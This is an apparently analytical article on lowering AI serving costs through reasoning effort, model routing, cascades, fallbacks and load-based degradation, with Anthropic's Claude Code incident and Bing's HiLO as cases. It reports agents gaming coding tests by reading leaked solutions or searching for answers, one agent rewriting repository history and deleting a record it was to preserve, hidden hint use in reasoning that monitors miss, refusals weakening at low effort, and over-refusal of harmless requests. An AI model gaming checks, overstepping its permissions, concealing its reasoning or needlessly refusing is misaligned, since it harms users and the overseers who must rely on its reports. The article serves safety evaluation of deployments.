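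The name of an effort level is a poor guide to how much a model reasons. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), researchers put 18 dilemmas to Claude Opus 5, 40 times each at every effort level. The model did no visible reasoning at the two lowest levels and reasoned on only about a fifth of the prompts at the highest. The researchers found no effect of effort level on its choices.

### What the extra tokens buy

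AI News reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, matched the score of an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, on the programming test SWE-bench Verified while using 76% fewer output tokens at medium effort. At high effort, Opus scored 4.3 points more than Sonnet with 48% fewer tokens. Moving from medium to high effort therefore raised Opus's score by 4.3 points but used about 2.2 times as many tokens, an increase from 24% to 52% of Sonnet's total.

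The gains from more reasoning tend to shrink at higher effort levels. Claude Fable 5.2 has five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), and Anthropic's *Effort* tells developers that high already provides most of the gain. The guide describes max as slower and more expensive than xhigh, often for only a small improvement.

Vendors tend to advertise scores measured near maximum reasoning effort. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* uses each model's highest available effort unless otherwise noted. The default effort is high on Fable 5.2 and medium on Opus 5.5, so a developer who doesn't change it may not get the advertised scores.

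### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming agent, and within six weeks made two other changes that hurt quality. The dates below come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published after it had reversed all three changes.

| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
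| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

When Opus 4.6 came out in February, Claude Code ran it at high effort by default. Some users found that it occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, and it made users' allowances last longer. Anthropic changed the default to medium and explained why in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company added start-up notices and made the effort selector more visible, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff". It restored the high default in April and chose xhigh for the new Opus 4.7.

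Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each request, so that the model has its reasons for past edits. The service also caches the conversation but drops the cache after a period of inactivity. If the user then returns, the whole conversation has to be processed again, which counts against the user's limit. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave the extreme case of a 900,000-token conversation, where a single message after an hour's break would use up a significant share of that limit (InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*). To reduce this processing, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. A bug instead cleared all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it repeat itself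 and pick odd tools. The altered history also no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits faster than expected.

Because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt asking for at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no loss in quality. During the investigation, the company removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The line limited visible text rather than hidden reasoning, but an agent's notes between tool calls may also be part of its reasoning.

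Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because many staff were using a different build from the public one. The bug appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed it, and finding the cause took more than a week. The tests of the length limit were too narrow. Because each change reached different users at different times, the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback.

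Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers on 23 April. It promised to have more staff use the exact public build and to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also promised a trial period and a gradual release for any change that might trade away intelligence. When the company tried its automated code reviewer on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug with access to the surrounding repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not.

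Users had been documenting the decline for weeks. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had gone from reading several files before an edit to editing sooner and making more mistakes. According to Nolan, this shift ran from late February into early March. It began before the first of Anthropic's three changes, so they can't explain all of it. Adaptive thinking, which arrived with Opus 4.6 in early February, is another possible cause. Cherny replied that Laurenzo had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, complained of sloppy work even at max effort, which the bug might explain but the lowered default can't.

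Many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude because it was short of chips. The company had suffered outages and tightened limits at peak hours. It answered that "we never intentionally degrade our models" and that the API, through which developers use the models directly, was unaffected. The denial is credible for the model itself, and the bug was an accident. But Anthropic did lower the default on purpose, partly to make users' allowances last longer, knowing that this would make Claude somewhat less capable. It is unclear from the public evidence whether a chip shortage also contributed. Anthropic displayed a notice about the lower default, although many users said they had missed it. The bug was an unannounced downgrade, and so was the length limit if users are right that nobody told them the prompt had changed.

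None of these accounts includes measurements of refusals or of how carefully the model used tools. The bug could have affected tool use. For example, an agent might work out that a folder holds the only copy of a customer's data, lose that conclusion on the next turn and delete the folder.

### Does less reasoning weaken refusals?

The strongest evidence that it can comes from Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They took 100 harmful requests and tested whether models would refuse when no single passage stated the harmful aim and the model had to infer it from pieces scattered through a long text. An answer counted as unsafe only if a judge model found that it fully served the aim. For gpt-oss-120b, the share of safe answers depended heavily on effort:

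| Surrounding text | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

The smaller gpt-oss-20b shows what changed. These are its results with 16,000 tokens of text:

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe | Did not recognise the harm | Complied with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
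| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, gpt-oss-120b usually pieced the request together without recognising it as harmful. An ordinary refusal test might well miss this weakness. When the same requests appeared in plain words within 64,000 tokens of text, the model gave safe answers 98% of the time in the main tests, compared with about 40% when it had to infer them.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The study tested four open models, including gpt-oss-20b, on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. A simple classifier used the model's internal state at the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliance, was between 76% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

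The researchers then cut the reasoning off at various points and had the model write eight final answers from each. If a share q of those answers are refusals, the remaining uncertainty is

4 × q × (1 − q)

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about what a 95-to-5 split gives. In 15 to 34% of runs, depending on the model, the written reasoning switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Most of these switches had no significant effect on the outcome.

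Turning reasoning off altogether left the usual decision unchanged on 70 to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning changed the decision, it made three of the models comply more with both harmful and harmless requests. It made gpt-oss-20b refuse more of both, so no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

The two results are compatible because the prompts differ. In most refusal tests, the prompt itself reveals the harm, so a model can decide whether to refuse while reading it. Ri and colleagues found that the signal of a coming refusal rose sharply just as the model finished the prompt. When a model must combine several facts to recognize the harm, it can't make that decision until it has done so. In research on ordinary questions, models likewise seem to settle on easy answers before they start reasoning, but do so much less often with hard ones.

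The reasoning lengths are also consistent with this. A fifth of gpt-oss-20b's average reasoning at high effort is about 777 characters, more than twice everything it wrote at low effort. Even if a decision settles in the first fifth of the long reasoning, the short reasoning may end before reaching that point.

Part of the gain at high effort may be general caution, since reasoning also made gpt-oss-20b refuse more harmless requests. Running harmless versions of the scattered requests at each effort level would show how much of the gain this explains. Both studies tested reasoning only in open models of moderate size, so they provide little evidence about the largest commercial models.

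### Honesty and conduct at different effort levels

Low effort may also make a model's reasoning less informative to someone monitoring it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) examines cases where a model adopts a preference hinted at in its input without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. In both gpt-oss models, these cases became rarer as effort rose, mainly because the models mentioned the hint more often. Some of the change could be due to the longer reasoning giving the judge more text in which to find a mention of the hint.

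Anthropic's guide warns that agents make fewer tool calls at lower effort and tend to act without first explaining their plan, which gives anyone watching less time to object. The guide adds that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort when its instructions are long.

More effort doesn't make every kind of conduct safer, though. Sun and colleagues found that on a programming test whose files contained the official solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After the researchers removed the solutions and restricted internet access, it still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low and 68.2% at xhigh. In another test, GLM-5.2 at max effort rewrote the history of a code repository and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve, while a run at lower effort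 passed. That was a single run, so it only shows that this can happen.

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the overall scores of five of six models, but all six became worse at handling conflict. Models gave in only at high effort in 66 cases and only at the default in 37. Results for simulated physical agents are mixed. In *RT-Safe* (2026), higher effort reduced a Claude Sonnet model's collision count from 38.2 to 20.9. As effort increased, GPT-5.6 Sol's count fell from 36.8 at low to 28.2 at medium, then rose to 31.5.

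A developer's overall safety results don't show how a model behaves at a particular effort level unless the developer states which level it tested. The summary in Anthropic's September 2026 system card (its report on testing a new model) rates Mythos 5.1 somewhat worse than recent Claude models on single harmful requests. An operator who plans to run the model at low effort can't tell from this rating whether it would handle such requests better or worse at that setting.

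### When more reasoning does harm

Too much reasoning can waste tokens or make the answer wrong. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, in which the model keeps reasoning after it has found the answer but doesn't change it, from harmful overthinking, in which it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. When harmful overthinking starts depends on the question. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), it started at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones.

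Sun and colleagues measured the waste on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where extra effort could not improve the result. The most expensive level cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. On one programming benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. Much of the increase came from input tokens, because the agent averaged 28.4 calls to the model instead of 14.7, and the model had to process the growing history on each call.

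Turning reasoning off can waste money in the same way. With no reasoning, a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost 4.58 times as much as it did at low effort and needed an average of 21.5 calls per task rather than 5.4.

Harmful overthinking is harder to establish because results also vary by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh it failed eight tasks it had solved at high, and solved five it had failed. Under the paired test used earlier for quantized models, if each of those 13 tasks were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues accept that such reversals may be noise.

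*CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, provides somewhat better evidence. On 200 questions, going from low to high reasoning effort raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but cut a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Reasoning longer about an image may give a model more details to misread.

At higher effort, a model can also do more than the user asked. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly lower at max than at xhigh on two programming benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*. In an example from Cheng-Yuan Lee, a benchmark developer, the right fix was a single character. Opus 5 changed only that character at low effort, but at xhigh it also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code. Fable 5 also did best at high effort rather than max on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, according to a correction to Anthropic's *System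 Card* (2026).

### Choosing a default and when to raise it

An operator should set the reasoning level explicitly, because the default changes between models. Anthropic made high the default again for Opus 4.8 and kept it for Opus 5, but Opus 5.5 defaults to medium. A company that upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying a level therefore moves from high to medium. Anthropic advises customers to test each new model at several levels instead of carrying over the old setting. The right default is the lowest level that stays within the operator's margins for both quality and safety.

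Those tests should include the waiting time. Sun and colleagues value it at the average American wage, $33.54 an hour:

total cost = API charge + $33.54 × seconds of waiting / 3,600

At 100 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens take 100 seconds. The wait costs $0.93, and the tokens cost $0.25 at Opus 5's price of $25 per million. If someone is waiting for the answer, a lower level may save far more than the reduction in the bill. The formula overstates the saving for jobs that run overnight.

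For individual requests, the best signal for raising effort is a failed check. Models are poor at choosing a level from the task description alone. Sun and colleagues found no consistent advantage over choosing at random. Starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest after a failure worked much better. If a share f of tasks fails at low effort, the average cost is

cost = cost at low + f × cost at high

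This policy is cheaper than always using high effort when the share of tasks that pass at low effort is greater than the cost of low effort divided by the cost of high effort. If high effort costs 2.5 times as much, low effort must succeed on more than 40% of tasks. On the command-line tasks, the policy raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73.0% to 84.3% and cut its cost by 30.5%, compared with always using its top level. But four of the eight models cost more under the policy. The gain in success also came partly from the second attempt, which the fixed-effort runs didn't include.

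The policy needs a reliable check, such as a set of software tests, and it doesn't catch requests the model should have refused. A harmful program that works passes its tests, so the service never retries the request at higher effort. An operator should instead raise effort in advance for requests that resemble the known weak spots, such as long documents from unknown sources and agent tasks with irreversible steps. On newer Claude models a developer can raise the effort level for one message without losing the cached conversation, whereas changing the setting for the whole request can force the service to reprocess the earlier text.

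The refusal tests described for quantized models also apply here, except that the model stays at its original precision and only the effort level changes. The tests should include the lowest effort level that a user or automatic rule can select. Some prompts should have a harmful aim that becomes clear only from reading a long document, and these should be paired with harmless documents of the same form to catch needless refusals.

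## Sending requests to a cheaper model or running only part of one

At a lower effort level, a model writes fewer tokens, but each token takes as much compute as before. Using a smaller model, or running only some of a large model's layers, reduces the compute per token. The operator then has to choose which requests to handle this way, and a poor choice can make a service less safe even though the models themselves haven't changed.

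### Four designs

A difficulty router picks a model before any of them starts answering. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) describes a simple one that divides questions between two older models, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, which costs 24.5 times as much. The software turns each question into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small classifier uses them to estimate the probability that Mixtral will be good enough. Questions with a probability above a threshold go to Mixtral and the rest go to GPT-4. The classifier learned from questions with graded answers from both models, and choosing Mixtral counted as a mistake only if Mixtral was wrong and GPT-4 was right.

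A cascade sends every request to a small model first. If the answer fails a check, the request goes to a larger model instead of back to the same model at higher effort. The check may use software tests, a second model or the small model's own confidence. A cascade has more information than a router because it can examine an actual answer, but users with hard questions have to wait for both models.

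A fallback after a usage limit depends on how many messages a user has sent, regardless of what the request contains. Once the user reaches the limit, the service sends each new message and the conversation so far to a cheaper model until the count resets. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, subscribers on two plans could send 160 messages every three hours before ChatGPT switched them to a mini version. Some services also switch models when traffic is heavy.

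With partial execution, the operator keeps the large model but doesn't run all of it. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts a list of numbers, and an output layer turns the final list into probabilities for the next token. In early exit, the software applies the output layer partway up the stack, say after layer 20 of 40. If one token is already probable enough, the model writes it and skips the other 20 layers. If half of all tokens exit there, the model runs an average of 30 layers per token, which cuts the arithmetic by a quarter. Later tokens that go through all 40 layers still need the upper layers' cache entries for the tokens that exited, so the software has to compute or approximate those entries.

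Layer skipping drops the same layers for every token, whether the request is easy or hard. The model can often still work because each layer only adjusts the numbers it receives. A mixture-of-experts model already runs only a few experts per token, but the operator can make it run even fewer, for example 4 instead of 8.

Early exit and using fewer experts save less when many users share a batch. During decode, the chips must read the weights of a layer or expert if even one token in the batch uses them. Suppose a layer has 256 experts and each token in a batch of 100 is sent to experts at random. With 8 experts per token, the batch uses about 96% of the experts, and with 4 it still uses 79%. Halving the experts per token therefore means the chips read only 17% fewer expert weights.

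An exit rule measures the model's confidence in its next token. That confidence may be high at an early layer, before later layers have helped to recognise a harmful request. For safety purposes, the operator should therefore treat a partly run model as a different model and test its refusals as carefully as those of a quantized version.

### What a cascade saves after its mistakes

Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per request and the large one 10, and the cascade passes on 30% of requests:

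average cost = 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4

The cascade's average cost of 4 per request is 60% less than the cost of sending everything to the large model. A router that sent the same 30% of requests straight to the large model would average 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, because it wouldn't run the small model on them first. If checking each of the small model's answers costs as much as a call to that model, the cascade's average rises to 5 and the saving falls to 50%.

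The calculation so far leaves out wrong answers that pass the check. Suppose the large model would have been right on 5% of the requests where the small model's wrong answer goes through. The cascade keeps 70% of requests, so these mistakes affect 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5% of the total. If each one costs 50 units to put right, the average becomes

4 + 0.035 × 50 = 5.75

and the saving drops to 42.5%. It disappears when a mistake costs about 171 units. If a call to the large model costs 2 cents, that is 34 cents. Five minutes of someone's time, at the average wage of $33.54 an hour used earlier, comes to $2.80. At that price per mistake, the cascade costs nearly 11 cents per request, five times as much as using the large model for everything.

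Real routers can make far more mistakes than this. These are Uddin and Bauer's results on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, the school mathematics problems:

| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions sent to Mixtral | 90.3% | 36.7% |
| Saving compared with GPT-4 alone | 87% | 35% |
| Mixtral wrong and GPT-4 right, among questions sent to Mixtral | 19.1% | 28.0% |
| The same, if every question went to Mixtral | about 22% | about 35% |

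On MMLU, the classifier sent nine in ten questions to the cheaper model and avoided few of the mistakes. Both models are old, so the error rates are out of date, but an 87% saving alongside a 19.1% error rate shows why an operator needs both figures.

The paper introduces a way to set the threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit with 90% confidence. The method stayed within both limits tested, 20% and 30%. A threshold tuned in the usual way exceeded the limit on GSM8K, with an error rate of 31.7%. "Safety" in the paper's title means only that the cheap model's answers are correct often enough. The limit applies to the average error rate, so the rate on one subject can be much higher, and the guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions.

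Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose counting the cost of failures along with the rest:

cost per request = running the models + retries + human review + Σ (probability of a failure × its damage)

*RADE* also warns against ranking systems by cost per correct answer. For example, suppose one system costs 1 cent per request and gets 20% right, while another costs 10 cents and gets 90% right. Each correct answer costs 5 cents with the first system and about 11 cents with the second. But if a correct answer is worth a dollar, the first system nets 19 cents per request and the second nets 80. *RADE* is a position paper without experiments, and its formula is only as good as the operator's estimates of failures and damage.

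### Easy questions with dangerous answers

A router trained on right and wrong answers learns to predict only difficulty, which is the chance that the small model fails. Risk also depends on what happens if it does. A small model will usually answer correctly when asked whether someone on a blood thinner can take ibuprofen, but a wrong answer may lead to internal bleeding. A competition mathematics problem is much harder, yet a wrong answer hurts nobody.

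Suppose a service gets 1,000 requests, of which 50 are high-risk. Most of those are short questions about medicines, chemicals or symptoms, which look easy:

| Kind of request | Number | Model chosen by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and easy | 660 | small |
| Ordinary and hard | 290 | large |
| High-risk and easy | 40 | small |
| High-risk and hard | 10 | large |

The router sends 80% of the high-risk requests to the small model. With the prices above, the 1,000 requests cost 3,700 units, 63% less than sending them all to the large model. Suppose that on the 40 easy high-risk requests the small model makes a harmful mistake 4% of the time and the large one 1%. Moving all 40 to the large model would prevent 1.2 harmful mistakes and cost another 360 units, reducing the saving only from 63% to 59%. At 2 cents per large-model call, preventing each harmful mistake would cost 60 cents.

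A message limit can be worse than a difficulty router here. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for three hours about a personal crisis is more likely than most users to reach the limit and be switched to the weaker model mid-conversation.

Requests that a model should refuse often look easy as well. A threatening letter is short and takes no expertise to write. In a cascade, a fluent threatening letter passes most checks, just as a working harmful program passes its tests, while a refusal may look like a failure and go to the large model for another try. If the small model complies with 20% of harmful requests and the large one with 1%, and their decisions are independent, the cascade complies with

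0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 20.8%

This is worse than either model alone. The check should treat refusals separately from failed answers. Passing a refused request to the large model can still be useful when the small model has turned away a harmless request, but then the large model's decision has to be reliable.

### Which model gets the harmful requests

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, a benchmark published at the computational linguistics conference EACL, tested five routers on everyday tasks and on 50 harmful requests. Three were open routers that chose between GPT-4o and a much smaller model. The other two were commercial routers from Amazon's Bedrock service, each choosing between two models from one developer. These are the percentages that each router sent to the stronger model:

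| Router | Simple programming tasks | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (open) | 100 | 4 |
| BERT-based (open) | 100 | 8 |
| Llama-based (open) | 92 | 48 |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 32 | 69.3 |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30 | 10 |

The BERT-based router, built on a small language model from 2018, sent even trivial programming tasks to the strongest model but gave the weaker one most attempts to bypass safeguards. It seems to have routed requests by topic rather than difficulty, since it also sent the strongest model 98% of the simplest mathematics problems and 94% of translation requests.

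The smaller model in the safety tests was Mistral-7B, which complied with every harmful request. GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones. The matrix factorisation router would have sent 96% of those to Mistral-7B, so they would have succeeded, whereas none would have if GPT-4o had answered them all.

The training data may explain this. The open routers were trained on about 80,000 votes in which people compared responses from two models, plus 120,000 synthetic examples. If voters preferred answers over refusals, the routers would have learned that weak models do well on harmful requests. Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of the 48 harmful requests sent to the weak model closely resembled examples in the training data, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

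Fifty requests is a small sample, but choosing between the models at random with equal odds would almost never send as few as two to the stronger one. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current small models may refuse much more reliably than Mistral-7B did. The study also doesn't report how often the Bedrock pairs gave harmful answers. If the weaker Anthropic model refused most of the requests it received, as it may have, the 10% figure would matter little. Users can also influence which model answers by changing how they word a request.

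An operator could instead train a router to pick the model least likely to give a harmful answer. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, found that this gains little on kinds of requests the router hasn't seen before. They used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful prompts and held back whole categories of harm from training. The models the router picked gave harmful answers to 8.2% of the held-back prompts, compared with 11.3% for the single model that looked best in training. With pools of only two models, the figures were 22.3% and 23.0%. In more than four-fifths of the tests, the router sent every held-back prompt to the model that had looked best in training.

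How good a router looks depends on what it is compared with. At least one major benchmark compares routers with the single model that did best on the test, which no operator could know in advance. On the 44 models, choosing with hindsight for each held-back group gave no harmful answers, and the router looked like a failure by comparison. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the prompts at random, so that the router had seen every category, the advantage of hindsight was at most 3 percentage points. *Who Routes the Router* (2025) raises related objections to router benchmarks, including a narrow range of tasks and badly balanced sets of models.

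For risky requests, then, one well-tested model may do about as well as an elaborate safety router. But it shouldn't handle every request, because the model with the lowest harm in the pool of 44 refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI tells users that it switches models, but it says less about the safety of its fallbacks. Users could turn off the automatic switch from GPT-5.5 Instant to the slower Thinking version. Company administrators could set the automatic router to use a mini version instead, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits*. The fallback models are harder to examine. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini became the fallback for users who reached certain limits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that it doesn't appear in the menu of models, so users can try it only after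 reaching a limit.

It is unclear whether each fallback model gets its own safety evaluation. When GPT-4.1 mini became the fallback for free users in May 2025, OpenAI reported that the model had gone through the standard safety evaluations and published the results (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026)). The July 2026 note on GPT-5.5 Instant Mini lists better tone, stronger personalisation and fewer factual errors, but doesn't mention safety tests. OpenAI may well have run them, but customers can't tell from the announcement.

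Many people now get the smaller model by default rather than as a fallback. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI lifted the limit on text chats for free accounts in August and gave those accounts only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model of its family. Since October, the Free and Go plans have used GPT-6 Luna, while most paid plans use GPT-6 Sol. The plan now determines which model answers an ordinary question, so the smaller model handles both easy and high-risk questions.

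OpenAI has also routed requests by risk. In 2025 it sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, regardless of difficulty. By October that year it had trained GPT-5 Instant to match the reasoning model on these conversations, and it began sending them to GPT-5 Instant because it answered faster. So a faster model can take over high-risk requests once tests on those requests support the change.

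Anthropic's fallbacks are triggered by risk rather than cost. Classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, including any files and search results the model reads. If they flag a request as possible offensive hacking, for instance, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the user sees a notice and that each answer is labeled with the model that wrote it. Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems, which can also block the request. Developers who use the API have to opt in to the fallback, or flagged requests will stop without an answer from Opus 4.8.

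The weaker model is the safer choice here, unlike in the benchmark from Kassem and colleagues, because the models are weak in different ways. Flagged biology requests go from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5 because Opus 5 knows less that would help someone cause serious harm, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Mistral-7B was weaker in that it hardly refused anything. The harm a model can do depends on both how readily it complies and how useful its help is. A less capable model with sound refusals is therefore safer for a request to design a pathogen, while the more capable model is usually safer for a question about a drug dose, where the danger is a mistake.

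### Rules for a mixed set of models

The operator should decide which models may handle a request by its risk before considering its difficulty. A first check looks for dangerous topics, signs of distress and actions that are hard to undo, such as a payment, and produces a list of permitted models. The difficulty router then picks the cheapest adequate model from that list. A single score combining risk and difficulty would be simpler, but low difficulty could then offset high risk. Abbas and colleagues also separate the two, treating severe harms as fixed limits that no saving can offset. They rightly advise that a model may draft the message explaining a refund, but a separate check should authorise the refund.

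Any fallback model must also be on the same list. If a user reaches a limit during a high-risk conversation, the service should keep using the permitted model for the rest of it, or stop and tell the user where to get help. Silently switching to a model outside the list would defeat its purpose. Anthropic enforces a similar rule for its own customers. According to June 2026 documentation for Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Fable 5 could fall back only to models on a published list, which then contained just Opus 4.8.

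Every model in the pool needs its own safety tests, because the risk check will miss some requests. If it misses 10% of the 40 easy high-risk requests in the example, the small model still gets four of them. The operator should also send the harmful test prompts through the whole system, since the refusal rate depends on where those prompts go:

system refusal rate = Σ (share of harmful requests sent to a model × that model's refusal rate)

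Suppose the large model refuses 99% of harmful requests and the small one refuses 80%. If the operator assumes that harmful requests split like ordinary traffic, with 70% going to the small model, the expected refusal rate is 85.7%. If the router sends 96% of them to the small model, as the matrix factorisation router did, the rate is 80.8%. The tests should also include conversations that one model starts and another finishes, because a small model may behave differently when it continues from thirty messages by a stronger one.

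Finally, the service should log which model answered each request and why the router chose it. Suppose a small model handles 10% of traffic, and a faulty update raises its error rate from 2% to 12%. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 3%, which could pass for normal variation, but a log by model shows the sixfold increase. Anthropic's API marks answers that come from a fallback, according to the company's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, so its customers can keep such a log too. OpenAI's monitoring caught a related problem in June 2025, when automated tools detected a rise in flagged content after an update meant to improve the length of o4-mini's answers. OpenAI withdrew the update within a week.

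## Lowering quality automatically when traffic rises

If demand exceeds capacity for only a few hours a week, software can switch the service during those hours to a version that uses less compute, then switch it back afterwards. That version serves as a degraded mode, a defined operating state with lower quality than normal service. The danger is that a surge may move many users at once onto a version the operator has hardly tested.

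Every few seconds or minutes, the software measures load, for example the length of the queue or the share of chip time in use, and compares the result with a threshold. If load is above the threshold, the software switches to a mode that uses less compute. It switches back once load has fallen far enough.

### The Brownout design

Engineers were already simplifying web pages under heavy load in the late 1990s, but the design usually cited as the origin of this loop comes from Klein, Maggio and colleagues (2014), in *Brownout*. The name refers to the voltage drops that power companies use to prevent a blackout. In an online shop, a product page has to show the product, but recommendations of similar products are optional, and computing them takes a lot of processor time. A setting called the dimmer, between 0 and 1, gives the probability that the shop computes recommendations for a page.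 At regular intervals a controller adjusts it:

new dimmer = old dimmer + ((1 − p) / a) × (target response time − measured response time)

Here a is the estimated effect of the dimmer on response time, and p is a number between 0 and 1. The higher p is, the less the controller changes the dimmer at each step. Suppose pages take 1.6 seconds with the dimmer at 0.8, and the target is 1 second. The estimate of a is 1.6 / 0.8 = 2. The controller then lowers the dimmer by 0.15, to 0.65, if p is 0.5, but by only 0.03, to 0.77, if p is 0.9.

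A fast controller recovers sooner but tends to overreact. When the number of users on a test auction site jumped from 200 to 800, the site took 22 seconds to adapt with p = 0.5 and 66 seconds with p = 0.9. The faster controller also restored recommendations too quickly, which pushed response times back above the 2 seconds that users tolerate. The slower controller can handle a worse estimate of a. It stays stable if the true value is less than 20 times the estimate, compared with 4 times for the faster one. In tests with changing processor capacity, p = 0.8 gave the best balance.

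A website can easily cut recommendations when traffic rises because the rest of the page is the same without them. A language model's answer has no such optional part, so lower precision or less reasoning changes the answer itself. The operator therefore has to test the answers users get when quality is lowered.

### How separate cuts failed at Bing

Microsoft's search engine Bing has over a billion monthly users. It consists of many services that call one another, and some of them run AI models. For years, each service monitored its own load and cut back by its own rules, for instance by turning off features or using cruder calculations. Bing stayed available more than 99.95% of the time, but *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which search results got much worse even though the overloaded service never went down.

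The incident began with a new feature that made extra calls to a service running models for several parts of Bing. The feature had passed its tests on a fraction of the traffic. After the full release, one data centre was already close to its limit when a spike of less than ten minutes pushed it over. The model service cut back to protect itself, but the services that depended on it kept calling at the same rate because nothing coordinated them, and delays and errors spread. The relevance of results, which Bing measures with a score called OneDCG, fell by 1.11 points, exceeding Microsoft's limit of 0.5 for a drop during overload.

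Results also became inconsistent. Bing's engineers send the same query twice in the same time window and calculate

stability = pairs with identical responses / all pairs

Stability fell from about 90% to about 63% and took more than four hours to recover. For another two days, relevance dipped whenever load rose, until engineers reduced the extra calls.

Each service had followed its own policy, but the combination caused the damage. A dozen services with two levels each can produce 2^12 = 4,096 combinations, far more than anyone will test.

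### Six states tested in advance

HiLO (High Load Optimizer), which Bing has used since 2025, picks one state for a whole product instead. Each service reports a load factor based on whatever limits it, such as processor use for ranking, GPU use for models, or queue length for services that wait on the network. Load factors don't have to be comparable between services, as long as a higher one means a greater risk of overload. Every two minutes, HiLO combines them and selects one of six states, from L0 (normal) to L5 (most degraded). Each state sets a level for every participating service, including how often it may call other services. Web search and image search can be in different states at the same time, and operators can choose to degrade low-priority requests first.

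Engineers define the states in advance to meet a goal such as handling twice the usual peak without rejecting requests. Each team lists what its service could cut, estimates how much each cut would reduce load and relevance, and checks the estimates in experiments. If a service can reduce its load only by receiving fewer calls, its team agrees on cuts with the teams that make those calls. The product's owners then combine the service levels into progressively more degraded states, and discard or adjust any that hurt users more than the targets allow.

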